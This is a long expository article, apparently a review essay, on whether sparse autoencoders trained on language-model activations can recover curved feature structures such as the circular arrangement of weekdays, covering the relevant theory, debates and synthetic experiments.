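# Whether sparse autoencoders can find features that are not separate linear directions

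## What a sparse autoencoder assumes, and the objection to it

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those states into parts a person can interpret. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it holds a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. An activation usually has thousands of numbers, few of which mean much on their own. The sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. Researchers look at which texts a given entry is used for, find that one goes with Hebrew and another with legal language, and take the entries as a guide to what the model represents.

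Critics object that the form of the sum determines in advance what anyone will find. If a model represents some quantity as a position on a curve, an autoencoder built from separate directions may return several separate entries, and someone reading the list would see no sign of a curve. The standard example is the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2024) found them arranged in order around a circle in the activations of language models. The same seven points can be described as seven unrelated directions or as seven places on a circle, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday.

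### Directions, and more of them than there are dimensions

The method rests on the linear representation hypothesis. A feature, in this literature, is a property of the input that the network itself represents, and the hypothesis holds that an activation x is a sum of fixed directions, one per feature:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M

Each a is a direction in activation space, and each z is a number for how strongly that feature is present. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". Its activation would contain a term for tennis, one for each player, one for a championship match, one for an event in England, and zeros for nearly everything else. The same researchers had earlier separated the hypothesis into two claims in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg,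 Kleinberg and Peng, 2026). The first, which the dispute over curves is mostly about, is that the network adds features together linearly. The second is that a linear function can read them back out.

A model seems to need far more features than it has dimensions. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be at right angles to one another, but many more can be nearly so. Superposition means using these extra, slightly overlapping directions to represent features. It works as long as few features are present at once, because the errors from overlap are small and add up only when many are present. Garg and colleagues cite the classical result that if at most k of M features are present on any input, on the order of k·log(M/k) dimensions are enough, provided the features may be read out nonlinearly. For a fixed k, the number of dimensions required therefore grows only with the logarithm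 of the number of features.

In this picture, the only constraint on where the directions point is that they stay nearly perpendicular. Two of them overlap because the space has too few dimensions for all of them to be exactly perpendicular. There is therefore no reason to expect the direction for Monday to lie closer to the one for Tuesday than to the one for Hebrew text.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

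A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder multiplies the activation by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset and sets every negative result to zero (an operation called ReLU). What comes out is a list of coefficients, usually much longer than the activation, none of them negative and most of them zero. Each slot in this list is a latent. The decoder assigns every latent a fixed vector of length one, its decoder direction, and adds these up in proportion to the coefficients:

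x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts both halves to minimise a loss, which Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write as

‖x − x̂‖² + λR(z)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. R is a penalty on using many latents or giving them large coefficients, and λ sets how much error to accept for a sparser description. The decoder directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise lengthen them and shrink the coefficients to match, which would lower a penalty on coefficient size without using fewer latents.

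The common versions differ in how they enforce sparsity. The L1 version penalises the sum of the coefficients, which also shrinks coefficients that should be large. TopK keeps the k largest coefficients for each activation and sets the rest to zero, so it enforces sparsity exactly, without a penalty. JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes the result as close to on-off behaviour. These choices affect which latents fire and how strongly, but in every version the output is a sum of a few fixed directions with non-negative coefficients. This is the linear representation hypothesis written as a trainable formula. The loss has no term for how the decoder directions lie relative to one another.

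### A direction, a plane, a circle and a path

Writers on this subject often run together four kinds of structure that make different demands on the method.

A single direction represents how much of something is present, such as Hebrew. A flat subspace has several dimensions, and activations can lie anywhere in it. If a model stored map locations as two independent coordinates, the locations would fill a plane, and any pair of axes in that plane would describe them equally well. A list of directions for the plane is therefore partly arbitrary, even though the plane has no curvature.

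A manifold, in the loose sense usual here, is a smooth curve or surface along which a continuous quantity varies. The weekday circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one number, the angle, locates a point on it. Its embedding dimension is 2, because the circle lies in a plane. An analyst who finds the plane has still missed the shape, because the activations lie along the circle and the points in the middle don't represent any day. Bhalla and colleagues admit that the term "manifold" is partly convention and partly hope, and that it remains an open question whether real activations satisfy the strict definition.

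A trajectory is a sequence of activations, usually in token order. Shuffling the activations destroys the trajectory but doesn't change any manifold they lie on, because a manifold is only a set of points. The weekday circle is a manifold but not a trajectory, because its days are in calendar order, while a text can mention Friday and then Tuesday. A standard sparse autoencoder encodes each activation separately, so its loss doesn't depend on token order.

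### Two forms of the objection

The strong form of the objection is that a sparse autoencoder cannot reconstruct curved structure, and the weaker form is that it reconstructs the structure well enough but represents it as separate items.

Plane geometry refutes most of the strong form of the objection. Suppose seven latents have decoder directions pointing at the seven days, about 51 degrees apart. One latent can then reconstruct each day exactly. A point between Tuesday and Wednesday takes two, because every point on the arc between two neighbouring directions is a positive weighted sum of them. Seven latents, with at most two active at a time, can therefore reconstruct the entire circle exactly. Error appears only if the sparsity setting allows just one latent per input. That error is largest halfway between two days, at about 43% of the radius, and adding latents can make it arbitrarily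 small.

Part of the strong claim still holds, because real autoencoders never reconstruct activations perfectly. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) cites evidence that language-model activations may contain a strongly nonlinear component, and some of the remaining error could come from structure that no practical list of directions would capture.

The weaker form of the objection is harder to dismiss, so most of the argument concerns it. Bhalla and colleagues reason that when reconstruction is good, the coefficients must preserve the geometry, so the remaining question is whether they organise it in a way anyone can use. The seven-latent dictionary does well on both error and sparsity, but its list of latents (Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and so on) doesn't show that Monday is next to Tuesday. That information is in the angles between the decoder directions and in which latents fire together,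 so a person who inspects latents one at a time misses it. Training reduces reconstruction error, which can be equally low whether the true structure is seven separate directions or a circle.

### Mendel, Olah and Smith

The objection in its current form comes from three informal pieces written in the summer of 2024 by people who worked on sparse autoencoders or in closely related areas.

In *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), Jake Mendel of Apollo Research proposed testing whether we understand an activation space by describing it to somebody else in concepts we understand and seeing whether they can build a working equivalent. He argued that a sparse autoencoder's labels would not be enough for this, even with perfect reconstruction and an accurate label on every latent, because the copy would also need each direction in its proper place. On his reading,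 the surprising part of the weekday result is that the seven directions are in order, which superposition gives no reason to expect, rather than that they resemble each other or share a plane. The decoder matrix could be sent along with the labels, but Mendel replied that an unexplained matrix of decoder directions is no better as an explanation than the model's raw weights.

Mendel's other evidence is weaker. Two-dimensional maps made with UMAP, a technique that places similar vectors near each other, show rich clusters of decoder directions where a pure superposition account would predict noise. The placement of the directions is therefore not random, but it may reflect similarities in the data, such as those among sentences about boats, rather than structure the model uses to compute. Mendel himself noted that a dataset contains far more structure than a model uses. He was "decently confident"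 that his ideas were directionally right, but acknowledged that better reconstruction and better labels would make it more likely that the latents are the best description.

Chris Olah responded to the paper by Engels and colleagues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He began by conceding that his team's earlier definition of a linear representation had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He thought the mathematical claim was much deeper. It requires that features combine by addition and that a feature grows more intense by scaling.

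A circle can meet both. Moving outward along the ray from the centre through Tuesday means more of Tuesday, and moving around the circle changes the day. So Olah counts the weekday circle as a linear feature with more than one dimension, which is consistent with the linear hypothesis. One can still treat each ray as a one-dimensional feature, but there are infinitely many rays and none is special. Researchers had earlier supported the hypothesis by reading a property out of activations with a linear function, or by adding a vector and watching the output change. Both procedures also work on a ray of a circle, so their success doesn't show whether a feature is an isolated direction or part of a circle.

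Olah suggested testing whether a feature is continuous by looking at the points between its known values. If the model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence of a continuous feature. He conceded that a set of one-dimensional features could probably parameterise any multidimensional one, so the choice is partly a matter of which description is more natural. He had little confidence that his definitions would last, but he was firm that researchers would have to start again if addition and scaling themselves failed.

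In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024), an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, criticized a broader set of assumptions. He distinguished a weak linear representation hypothesis, that some or many features are directions, from a strong one, that all or nearly all are. He also found an assumption throughout the field's practice that each direction has one meaning a person can understand in isolation. If the strong hypothesis and this assumption were both true, a long enough list of latents would completely describe the model.

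Smith doubted that autoencoders with more latents get closer to the features a model actually uses. Suppose a model stores three colours and three shapes separately, using six directions. An autoencoder with latents to spare may learn nine, one for each coloured shape. At the extreme, it could have one latent per data point, a limit that Smith, following Leo Gao of OpenAI, dismissed as uninteresting. Nothing in this example is curved, so the objection applies more widely than the one based on the weekday circle. Latents can describe the data accurately without matching the features the network uses. Smith still held that considerable evidence supports the weak hypothesis and that the method can be useful without the strong one. He was unsure how firmly any individual researcher held the strong view, but his impression was that some did.

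Smith later became more critical, writing in a review of his own post that "is wrong" would have made a better title and that the field had largely moved away from the view. His main objection was a regress: if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, how does that feature understand the concept? This objection concerns human-readable meanings and has little bearing on circles. He thought a purely structural version, in which directions are the model's internal format whatever they mean, was more defensible, but he still doubted it. In the discussion under the post, he added that stronger versions seem to predict that sufficiently wide or well-tuned autoencoders should converge on one set of true features. He knew of no evidence for that, even in toy models.

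### Three answers

Peng and colleagues have since defended something close to that structural version. Their answer, the first of three, is that atomic features are real. On this view, activations decompose into one particular set of directions, and larger dictionaries with a suitable sparsity setting recover more and more of it. Someone who believes this can accept the weekday circle as a fact about where seven real directions happen to point.

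Another answer is that the curve is real and the latents represent it jointly. Bhalla and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. In capture, a small fixed group of latents fires everywhere on the circle, and their relative coefficients encode the position. In tiling, different latents fire on different stretches, as a Monday latent and a Tuesday latent would. Either way, someone who knows which latents belong together can in principle recover the circle, and the practical problem is finding the group.

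The remaining answer is that sparse autoencoders are the wrong tool. Bhalla and colleagues also provide part of the case for this. They argue that each latent still has only one direction and that the loss does not reward treating a shape coherently, and they call grouping the latents afterwards a workaround. Mendel had sketched a more radical version, in which latents are a by-product of some other organisation, much as topic clusters would appear in any space that arranged sentences by meaning. If that is right, researchers need models whose basic units are shapes.

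A network may store some features as directions and others as different shapes. For example, it could store "this text is in Hebrew" as a direction and the day of the week as a circle. If circles and other shapes turn out to be common, that would refute the strong linear representation hypothesis, which requires nearly every feature to be a direction, but not the weak one.

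## Mathematical arguments about what the training objective favours

Three, seven or twenty-four decoder directions can all reconstruct the weekday circle exactly. Which of these dictionaries training favours depends on their losses, which for a circle can be calculated with trigonometry alone. The figures for the circle, here and below, come from direct calculation rather than from any paper.

### What a circle costs

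Take a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, with data spread evenly around it, and N decoder directions of length 1 at equal spacing in the same plane. The gap between neighbouring directions is b = 2π/N radians. A point at an angle t past one direction is b − t short of the next, and the coefficients that rebuild it exactly from those two neighbours are

z₁ = sin(b − t)/sin b and z₂ = sin t/sin b

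Both activations are non-negative as long as the angle b between neighbouring decoder directions is less than half a turn, so covering the circle takes at least three directions. The sum of the activations, which sets the L1 penalty, is 1 when the point lies on a decoder direction and rises to 1/cos(b/2) midway between two neighbouring directions. The sum averages 2·tan(b/2)/b around the circle.

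If only one latent can be active per point, the best choice is the one with the nearest direction. If the angle to that direction is t, the best coefficient is cos t, which leaves a squared error of sin² t. The average squared error is 1/2 − sin(2π/N)/(4π/N).

| Directions (N) | Average L1 cost, exact reconstruction | Mean squared error, one active latent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.654 | 0.293 |
| 4 | 1.273 | 0.182 |
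| 8 | 1.055 | 0.050 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 0.006 |

The L1 penalty for an exact reconstruction can't be less than 1, because unit vectors whose coefficients add up to less than 1 don't reach the circle. Adding another direction therefore always lowers the average penalty, but by less and less. Going from eight directions to nine lowers it by 0.012, and going from 24 to 25 lowers it by less than 0.0005.

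The row for N = 4 also gives roughly the L1 penalty for capture. The natural way for a small fixed group of latents to represent the whole circle is with two perpendicular axes. Coefficients can't be negative, so each axis needs two latents pointing in opposite directions, for a total of four. The L1 penalty is about a fifth higher with these four latents than with eight tiles. It therefore favours tiling the circle when the autoencoder has latents to spare, even if a two-axis description would be far easier for a person to use.

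The preference is less clear when sparsity means the number of active latents, as it does in TopK. The exact code uses two latents at almost every point, whether the circle has three directions or 24, so there is no reason to add more directions if two latents can be active for the circle, but a strong reason if only one can. TopK's limit applies to the whole activation, including everything else the model represents at that token, so the number of latents left for the circle depends on the rest of the text.

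### Which latents can coexist

A circle alone in a plane is a very special case. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that an optimal dictionary must meet on any data at all. The analysis leaves out the encoder and lets every coefficient take whatever non-negative value minimises the average of

‖Wz + c − x‖² + 2λ‖z‖₁

where the columns of W are the decoder directions and c is a constant offset.

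If a dictionary is optimal, no small change to one latent's coefficients can lower this loss. This gives a simple test for two latents A and B. Let θ be the angle between their decoder directions and m the average coefficient of B over all the data. Across the inputs where A is off, B's coefficient divided by m has a smallest and a largest value, and 1 − cos θ must lie between them. The full condition covers all the other latents jointly. Each input where A is off gives a list of their coefficients, each divided by that latent's average over all the data, and some weighted average of these lists must equal the list of their values of 1 − cos θ.

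Two sparse latents that vary independently pass the test whatever the angle between their directions. The training objective can therefore hold atomic features stably if the network has them.

Hierarchical latents fail this test. Suppose latent A fires on dogs and latent B on labradors. B is always off when A is off, so the smallest and largest values are both zero, and the pair passes only if θ is zero, which would make their directions identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both latents, even if the network has a feature for dogs and another for labradors. It may instead have one latent per breed (feature splitting), or a dog latent that doesn't fire on labradors (feature absorption). Dorrell derives both from the same condition. Finding no nested latents in a dictionary therefore tells us very little about the network, because the objective favours dictionaries without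 them.

The condition also seems to hold in practice, despite the missing encoder. Dorrell checked it on a standard autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, using the kind of web text the autoencoder was trained on. There were no violations among the 14 million ordered pairs formed from about 3,700 of the more active latents. Non-exhaustive searches over sets of up to 100 latents also found none. The test can detect violations, since 146 pairs violated the condition when the same autoencoder was applied to activations from layer 4, and French, German and computer code also produced violations.

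What about weekdays? Dorrell works out the case of categories that never occur together, each with its own latent. If some inputs belong to no category, the arrangement passes when, for every category k,

Σ qⱼ(1 − cos θₖⱼ) ≤ 1

where the sum runs over the other categories and qⱼ is how often category j occurs. Suppose the seven days are equally common, each with frequency q. If their directions are at right angles, the sum is 6q. If they are evenly spaced around a circle, it is 7q, because the cosines from one day to the other six add up to −1. Since some inputs mention no day, 7q is less than 1 and both arrangements pass. So the condition that rules out the dog and labrador pair can't separate seven unrelated weekday directions from seven directions in calendar order.

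### Very wide dictionaries and curves

Dorrell also asks whether splitting ever stops as a dictionary grows. If two latents with different directions fire on an input, a single latent pointing straight at that input could reconstruct it equally well with a smaller coefficient total, for the same reason that the coefficient total for the circle can't fall below 1. So if adding latents carries no penalty, the best solution never uses more than one per input. Each latent then reconstructs all the data that lie along one ray from the offset c. When λ is close to zero, the best c is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data.

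This optimum needs one latent for each ray required to reach every data point further than λ from c. Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on data shaped like a cross, and only four ever fired, one per arm. Data on a straight line need at most two latents, pointing in opposite directions. This explains the pairs of opposite latents that other researchers had found in autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2, where each member of a pair fires on a large share of tokens.

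For a continuous circle, the number of latents has no limit. By symmetry, the geometric median is the centre, and every point on the circle lies on its own ray from there. Dorrell shows that a new latent can lower the loss if the reconstruction error exceeds λ at any data point. With N evenly spaced directions and the best possible coefficients, the largest error on the circle is λ/cos(b/2), where b is the angle between neighbouring directions. That is 1.08λ for eight directions and 1.009λ for 24. The error approaches λ as N grows but never reaches it, so adding another latent can always lower the loss.

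Continued splitting of latents as the dictionary grows does not show that a feature is a curve, because splitting depends on how many directions the data occupy as seen from c and has little to do with curvature. A straight line that misses c also puts every point on its own ray, and so does a flat disc. Even a single atomic feature would split if noise spread its activations slightly to either side of the ray. If a group of latents stops growing while others continue to split, it probably covers a few tight clusters or rays. This inference is a little safer, but it assumes that the autoencoder has been trained close to its optimum.

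The wide limit also has a more practical problem, because a real activation contains many things at once and the rays belong to whole activations, not just to their weekday parts. With unlimited latents, "Tuesday in a Hebrew legal text" gets its own latent. Smith had set aside this extreme of one latent per data point as uninteresting, and Dorrell calls the very wide setting unrealistic. Real dictionaries have far fewer latents than data points, and a latent used to refine a circle can't be used for anything else. The shrinking savings in the table suggest that a circle will get a moderate number of tiles, but the theory doesn't determine how many. Researchers have studied this competition for latents with a scaling model and with autoencoders trained on artificial circles.

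### The encoder adds its own restrictions

So far every coefficient has been free to take its best value. But the encoder in a standard autoencoder has to compute them all in one step, and *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that this limits which concepts a latent can pick out.

A latent's receptive field is the region of activation space where its coefficient is above zero. With ReLU, the latent fires when a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold, so the region is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU also gives a half-space. With TopK, a latent fires when its value is among the k largest, so the region is a union of pyramid-shaped regions that widen away from the origin. In a plane, these are angular sectors, like slices of a pie.

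A latent can fire on all of one concept and nothing else only if the concept fits such a region. ReLU and JumpReLU latents therefore suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from everything else. TopK latents suit concepts that differ by angle, and because k is the same for every input, they also suit concepts that all have the same number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues call this correspondence between encoders and data a duality. Researchers can use it to work out what an encoder assumes about the data, or to design an encoder for data whose structure they know, as Hindupur and colleagues did with SpaDE.

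They tested the idea on artificial clusters. In a two-dimensional dataset, a line could separate some clusters far from the origin, but not others near the origin. They scored how well single latents matched single clusters using F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU reached 1 on a separable cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK scored about the same on both, and not very well on either. A second dataset had clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, while the other encoders adjusted the number of active latents to the cluster.

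Hindupur and colleagues list weekdays and months among the concepts that a flat boundary can't separate. This doesn't seem right for individual days on a circle. The seven days are the corners of a regular heptagon, and a straight line can separate any one corner from the rest. A ReLU latent with a suitable threshold can fire on Tuesday alone, or on any other single arc of the circle.

A ReLU latent cannot fire on every weekday and stay off when the text mentions no day, unless the model also marks the presence of a day along a third direction. Within the plane of the circle, a latent fires on a half-plane, and any half-plane that contains the whole circle also contains its centre, where the activation would lie if no day were mentioned. The encoder therefore favours tiles, as the L1 penalty does.

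It also makes the tiles overlap. In the exact code above, a latent's coefficient peaks sharply at its own direction and falls off on both sides, and a single linear function cut off at zero can't produce that shape. Dorrell shows that latents generally have to suppress one another to reach the ideal coefficients, and a standard encoder has no connections for this. A standard encoder is good enough in special cases, for example when all decoder directions are at least 90 degrees apart, but neighbouring tiles are closer than that.

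A ReLU encoder can still reconstruct the circle exactly with eight directions if all thresholds are zero and each coefficient is half the cosine of the angle between the point and the latent's direction, or zero when the cosine is negative. However, four latents then fire at almost every point instead of two, and the average L1 norm rises from 1.055 back to 1.273. Raising the thresholds makes the code sparser but introduces error. Heavily overlapping latents may therefore reflect the limits of a one-step encoder rather than anything unusual about how the network stores the circle.

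### Defining capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues give these patterns formal definitions. Let M be a manifold with embedding dimension k. An autoencoder captures M at precision ε if there is one fixed set S of at most k latents such that

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every x on M

where the sum runs only over latents in S. For a circle, k is 2.

Tiling comes in two forms. In shattering, the sets of latents active at different places on the manifold are nearly disjoint, so different latents cover different parts, and a larger manifold needs more latents. In dilution, the active sets overlap substantially, but no group of k or fewer latents accounts for the whole manifold. Several latents cover each region redundantly, and the total number of latents can be ten times k.

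To distinguish the three using data, Bhalla and colleagues reduce every coefficient to on or off and fit an Ising model, a statistical model from physics, which gives each pair of latents a coupling. Once all the other latents are accounted for, the coupling is positive if one latent being on makes the other more likely to be on, and negative if it makes the other less likely to be on. For a group G of latents, they average the signs of the couplings over all pairs in G to get a number ρ between −1 and 1. The analyst also chooses a threshold τ between 0 and 1.

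| Regime | Size of the group | Average sign of couplings |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | about k | ρ ≥ τ |
| Shattering | much larger than k | ρ ≤ −τ |
| Dilution | much larger than k | between −τ and τ |

The circle shows that these boundaries are not sharp. In the exact eight-latent code, neighbouring latents fire together and more distant ones never do, so the couplings have mixed signs. Whether this counts as shattering or dilution depends on τ and on how the fitted model treats distant pairs, even though the code is a perfectly regular tiling. The signature for capture is worse, because it would miss the four-latent code, which is the closest that non-negative latents come to two-axis capture. The signature requires every pair of latents to fire together, but in this code latents that point in opposite directions never do.

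### The subspace recovery theorem

The main theoretical result of Bhalla and colleagues gives conditions under which capture happens. Suppose M lies in a flat subspace of dimension k. The theorem requires that

- some set of exactly k latents has decoder directions that span this subspace;
- the dictionary is incoherent, meaning that the absolute cosine between any two decoder directions is at most μ, with μ < 1/(2k − 1);
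- the reconstruction error on M is at most λ.

Then an idealised sparse decoder working with this dictionary captures M at a precision proportional to λ.

The proof uses classical results on sparse recovery. Any point on M, measured from the centre of the subspace, has a unique set of coefficients on the k spanning latents. The bound on μ guarantees that a sparse decoder choosing from the whole dictionary will pick those latents rather than a similar-looking combination. The decoder in the proof is orthogonal matching pursuit, which selects directions one at a time and refits the coefficients after each choice. Any coefficients outside the chosen set then add up to at most a multiple of λ, so dropping them has little effect. This multiple grows without limit as μ approaches 1/(2k − 1).

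The problem with the proof is that it allows negative coefficients, which a real autoencoder cannot have. Two directions with non-negative coefficients reach only the wedge between them, which is always less than half the plane. A circle centred on the origin therefore needs at least three latents, but the definition of capture allows only two. In an appendix, Bhalla and colleagues give two as the number needed to span a circle, which is correct when coefficients can be negative but not for an autoencoder.

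Moving the offset is not a good way to avoid this. If c sits at a corner of the square that encloses the circle, two latents with coefficients 1 + cos t and 1 + sin t reconstruct every point, where t is the point's angle around the circle. Their average L1 penalty is 2, almost twice that of eight tiles. The offset also applies to every input, so it would distort most of the data, which mentions no day, to help with a small part of it.

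Adding a third latent does not make the theorem apply either. For k = 2, its second condition, incoherence, requires μ below 1/3, which keeps any two decoder directions at least 70.5 degrees apart. Three directions in one plane always include a pair whose cosine is at least 1/2 in absolute value, so any plane with enough latents to cover the circle violates this condition. A tiling with eight directions also violates it, because neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.71.

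The theorem is more convincing for curves that don't go all the way round. If temperature runs along an arc of less than a quarter turn, two perpendicular latents can cover it with positive coefficients, and both fire along its whole length. A real autoencoder could capture the arc this way. But the theorem assumes a dictionary that already has exactly the right k directions and no others close to them. It doesn't show that training would produce one, and under an L1 penalty a third latent in the middle of the arc would lower the loss. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They distinguish the idealised decoder from the trained encoder and note that an autoencoder with more than k latents for a manifold doesn't need to reuse a fixed group of them.

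### Different networks with the same best dictionary

All of these results take the activations as given. The loss depends only on the activations and the dictionary, so two networks with the same activations have the same optimal dictionaries. Suppose one network has seven separate weekday features spaced evenly around a circle, and another stores the day as an angle that only ever takes those seven values. With enough latents, the L1 optimum for both is the same seven-latent dictionary. An analyst therefore cannot use a theorem about the objective to tell which of the two networks they are studying.

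The difference would appear in activations that ordinary text seldom produces, such as Olah's example of midnight on Tuesday, or in how later layers process a point between two days. Dorrell also writes that it is still unclear whether the linear representation hypothesis and superposition describe how networks store information.

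## Experiments on artificial data whose shapes are known

The calculations so far describe the best dictionary for a given shape. Training may not find that dictionary, and in a real network nobody knows the shape for certain. Several groups have therefore trained autoencoders on artificial data, to compare the result with a shape they chose.

### A precedent from neuroscience

An early example came from work on the hippocampus, a brain region with "place cells", neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Amil, Freire and Verschure (2024), in *Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder*, trained autoencoders with 1,000 hidden units on images taken at random positions and angles in simulated arenas. A "dense" version was trained only to reconstruct the images, while a "sparse" version was also penalized when its units fired together. Most units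 in the sparse version fired in one or two places, while many in the dense version fired almost everywhere.

The researchers also laid the images out on a two-dimensional map by similarity and outlined the region where each unit fired strongly. The sparse units' regions covered the map with very little overlap, while the dense units' regions overlapped much more. A linear decoder could recover the position about equally well from either version, so the penalty mainly changed how the units divided the space. The units of a similar autoencoder tiled sound frequencies from 10 to 80 Hz. When most of the training samples came from around 45 Hz, the tiles crowded together there.

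This is a precedent for tiling, but only weak evidence about the autoencoders used on language models. The experiment used a penalty that pushed the units to be uncorrelated instead of an L1 penalty, and this comes close to rewarding tiling directly. The decoder also had several nonlinear layers, so a unit did not correspond to one fixed direction.

### Circles, spheres and shells

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) used the standard design in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, training ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points from a circle and comparing dictionaries of 4, 8 and 24 latents. The decoder directions spread out around the circle, and each latent fired on a shorter arc in the larger dictionaries. The total loss fell slightly with each increase in latents and levelled off only after dozens of them. Training therefore finds the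 tilings that the L1 calculation favours.

Spheres in higher dimensions have room for far more tiles, and the loss on them was still falling at 10,000 latents. For spheres of dimension 6 to 8, the loss fell roughly as n^−0.05 as the number of latents, n, grew from 100 to 10,000, so multiplying n by ten lowered the loss by only about 11%.

Michaud and colleagues then let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, which turns the sphere into a thick shell. They regard this as more realistic because features can vary in intensity, as Engels and colleagues had seen in language models. Tiling stopped early, with the loss levelling off at about two latents per dimension, probably one for each direction along each axis. JumpReLU autoencoders stopped at about the same point.

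The L1 penalty alone doesn't explain this, because with ideal coefficients eight tiles have a lower penalty than four at every radius. The encoder's fixed thresholds are a likelier cause. A latent's input grows in proportion to the distance from the centre. If a threshold confines a latent to 45 degrees of arc at radius 1, the latent stays off everywhere at radius 0.5 and fires on 125 degrees at radius 2. A threshold of zero gives the same arc at every radius, but then using eight latents instead of four leaves the L1 penalty unchanged.

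If this is right, the result may not hold for TopK. A TopK encoder picks latents by rank, which doesn't change when the whole activation grows or shrinks, so it could tile a shell as easily as a sphere. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU.

### Competition for latents

To study how tiles compete with rarer features for latents, Michaud and colleagues adapted a model that Ari Brill had developed for the scaling of neural networks. They assume that each latent serves one feature, that its decoder direction lies in that feature's subspace, and that the subspaces are at right angles to one another. The expected loss is then a sum over features,

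p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of latents assigned to it, and Lᵢ is the loss that remains with that many latents. Training becomes a matter of dividing N latents among the features. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that feature absorption and overlapping directions violate these assumptions.

Suppose first that every feature is a single direction, either present or absent. One latent removes all the reconstruction error for such a feature, so the best dictionary of N latents covers the N most common features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), the total loss falls as N^−α, the kind of power law that researchers see when they train larger autoencoders.

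Now suppose that every feature is a manifold whose loss falls as n^−β. Another latent on feature i saves roughly pᵢ·β·nᵢ^−(1+β). At the optimum this saving is equal for all the features that have latents, which gives

nᵢ ∝ i^−γ, with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

If β is smaller than α, then γ is greater than 1, so the sum of i^−γ stays finite however many features there are. The most common manifolds then keep a fixed share of the latents as the dictionary grows, because the frequency of the next undiscovered feature drops faster than the benefit of another tile on a common manifold. The number of features discovered grows as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the ratio of discovered features to latents tends to zero. If β is larger than α, the number of features discovered grows in proportion to N.

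A single manifold is enough to cause the problem. In a simulation with α = 0.5, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold and all the others simple directions. With β far below α, an autoencoder with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features, because about 97 million latents went to the manifold. A short calculation gives a similar count. The last direction that should get a latent is the one for which i^−1.5 equals the saving from one more tile on the manifold, β·n^−(1+β). With β = 0.05 and nearly 100 million latents on the manifold, i is about 2.9 million.

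A weekday circle would not cause this problem. With ideal coefficients, the part of its L1 penalty that more tiles can remove falls roughly as 1/n², where n is the number of tiles, and this exponent of 2 is much larger than any plausible α. The problem comes from manifolds with many intrinsic dimensions, and the best-known examples in language models have one or two.

### Are real autoencoders in this regime?

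Michaud and colleagues say they don't resolve this, because they don't know the true frequencies of features or the shapes of real manifolds. They make some rough estimates in their appendix.

To estimate α, they ranked the latents of two autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, by how often each fires. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, the frequency fell with a slope of −0.74 in one dictionary and −0.57 in the other, on logarithmic axes. They infer that α is about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent matches one feature. But their own formula, in which frequencies fall as i^−(1+α), gives α = −0.26 and −0.43 for these slopes. Taken literally, these negative values would put both autoencoders in the harmless regime, since β is positive.

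The corrected numbers are not reassuring either, because tiling itself would flatten the curve. A common feature split among a thousand latents appears in the ranking as a thousand rarer ones. Michaud and colleagues warn about this kind of distortion. They also estimate α from how fast language models improve with size, which gives a value between 0.07 and 0.34, but they call this second estimate highly speculative.

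The β of 0.05 from the spheres is below that whole range, which would imply pathological scaling. But the results for the shells level off so early that β is effectively infinite, and Michaud and colleagues consider this probably the strongest argument that manifolds do not cause pathological scaling.

The researchers also looked for direct signs of crowding. If a great many latents tiled a low-dimensional manifold, neighbouring decoder directions would be almost parallel. In Gemma Scope dictionaries for one layer of a Gemma 2 model, few latents had such a close neighbour. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one the researchers examined, those neighbours never fired in over 250 million tokens. Autoencoders for Inception-v1, an image classifier, had many more close pairs, but these may be duplicates. This is evidence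 against heavy tiling of circles and other low-dimensional shapes in Gemma. It is weaker evidence about the manifolds that would absorb the most latents, because a sphere in six to eight dimensions can hold 10,000 directions with no two that close.

### Forty-eight shapes in one space

Michaud and colleagues trained each autoencoder on one shape at a time, whereas Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark in which the autoencoder has to separate shapes that are mixed together. The benchmark has eight types of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat disks and line segments. There are six variants of each type, making 48 shapes, and each shape lies in its own randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space. To make a sample, they choose four shapes at random, pick a random point on each, and add the four points together with a little noise.

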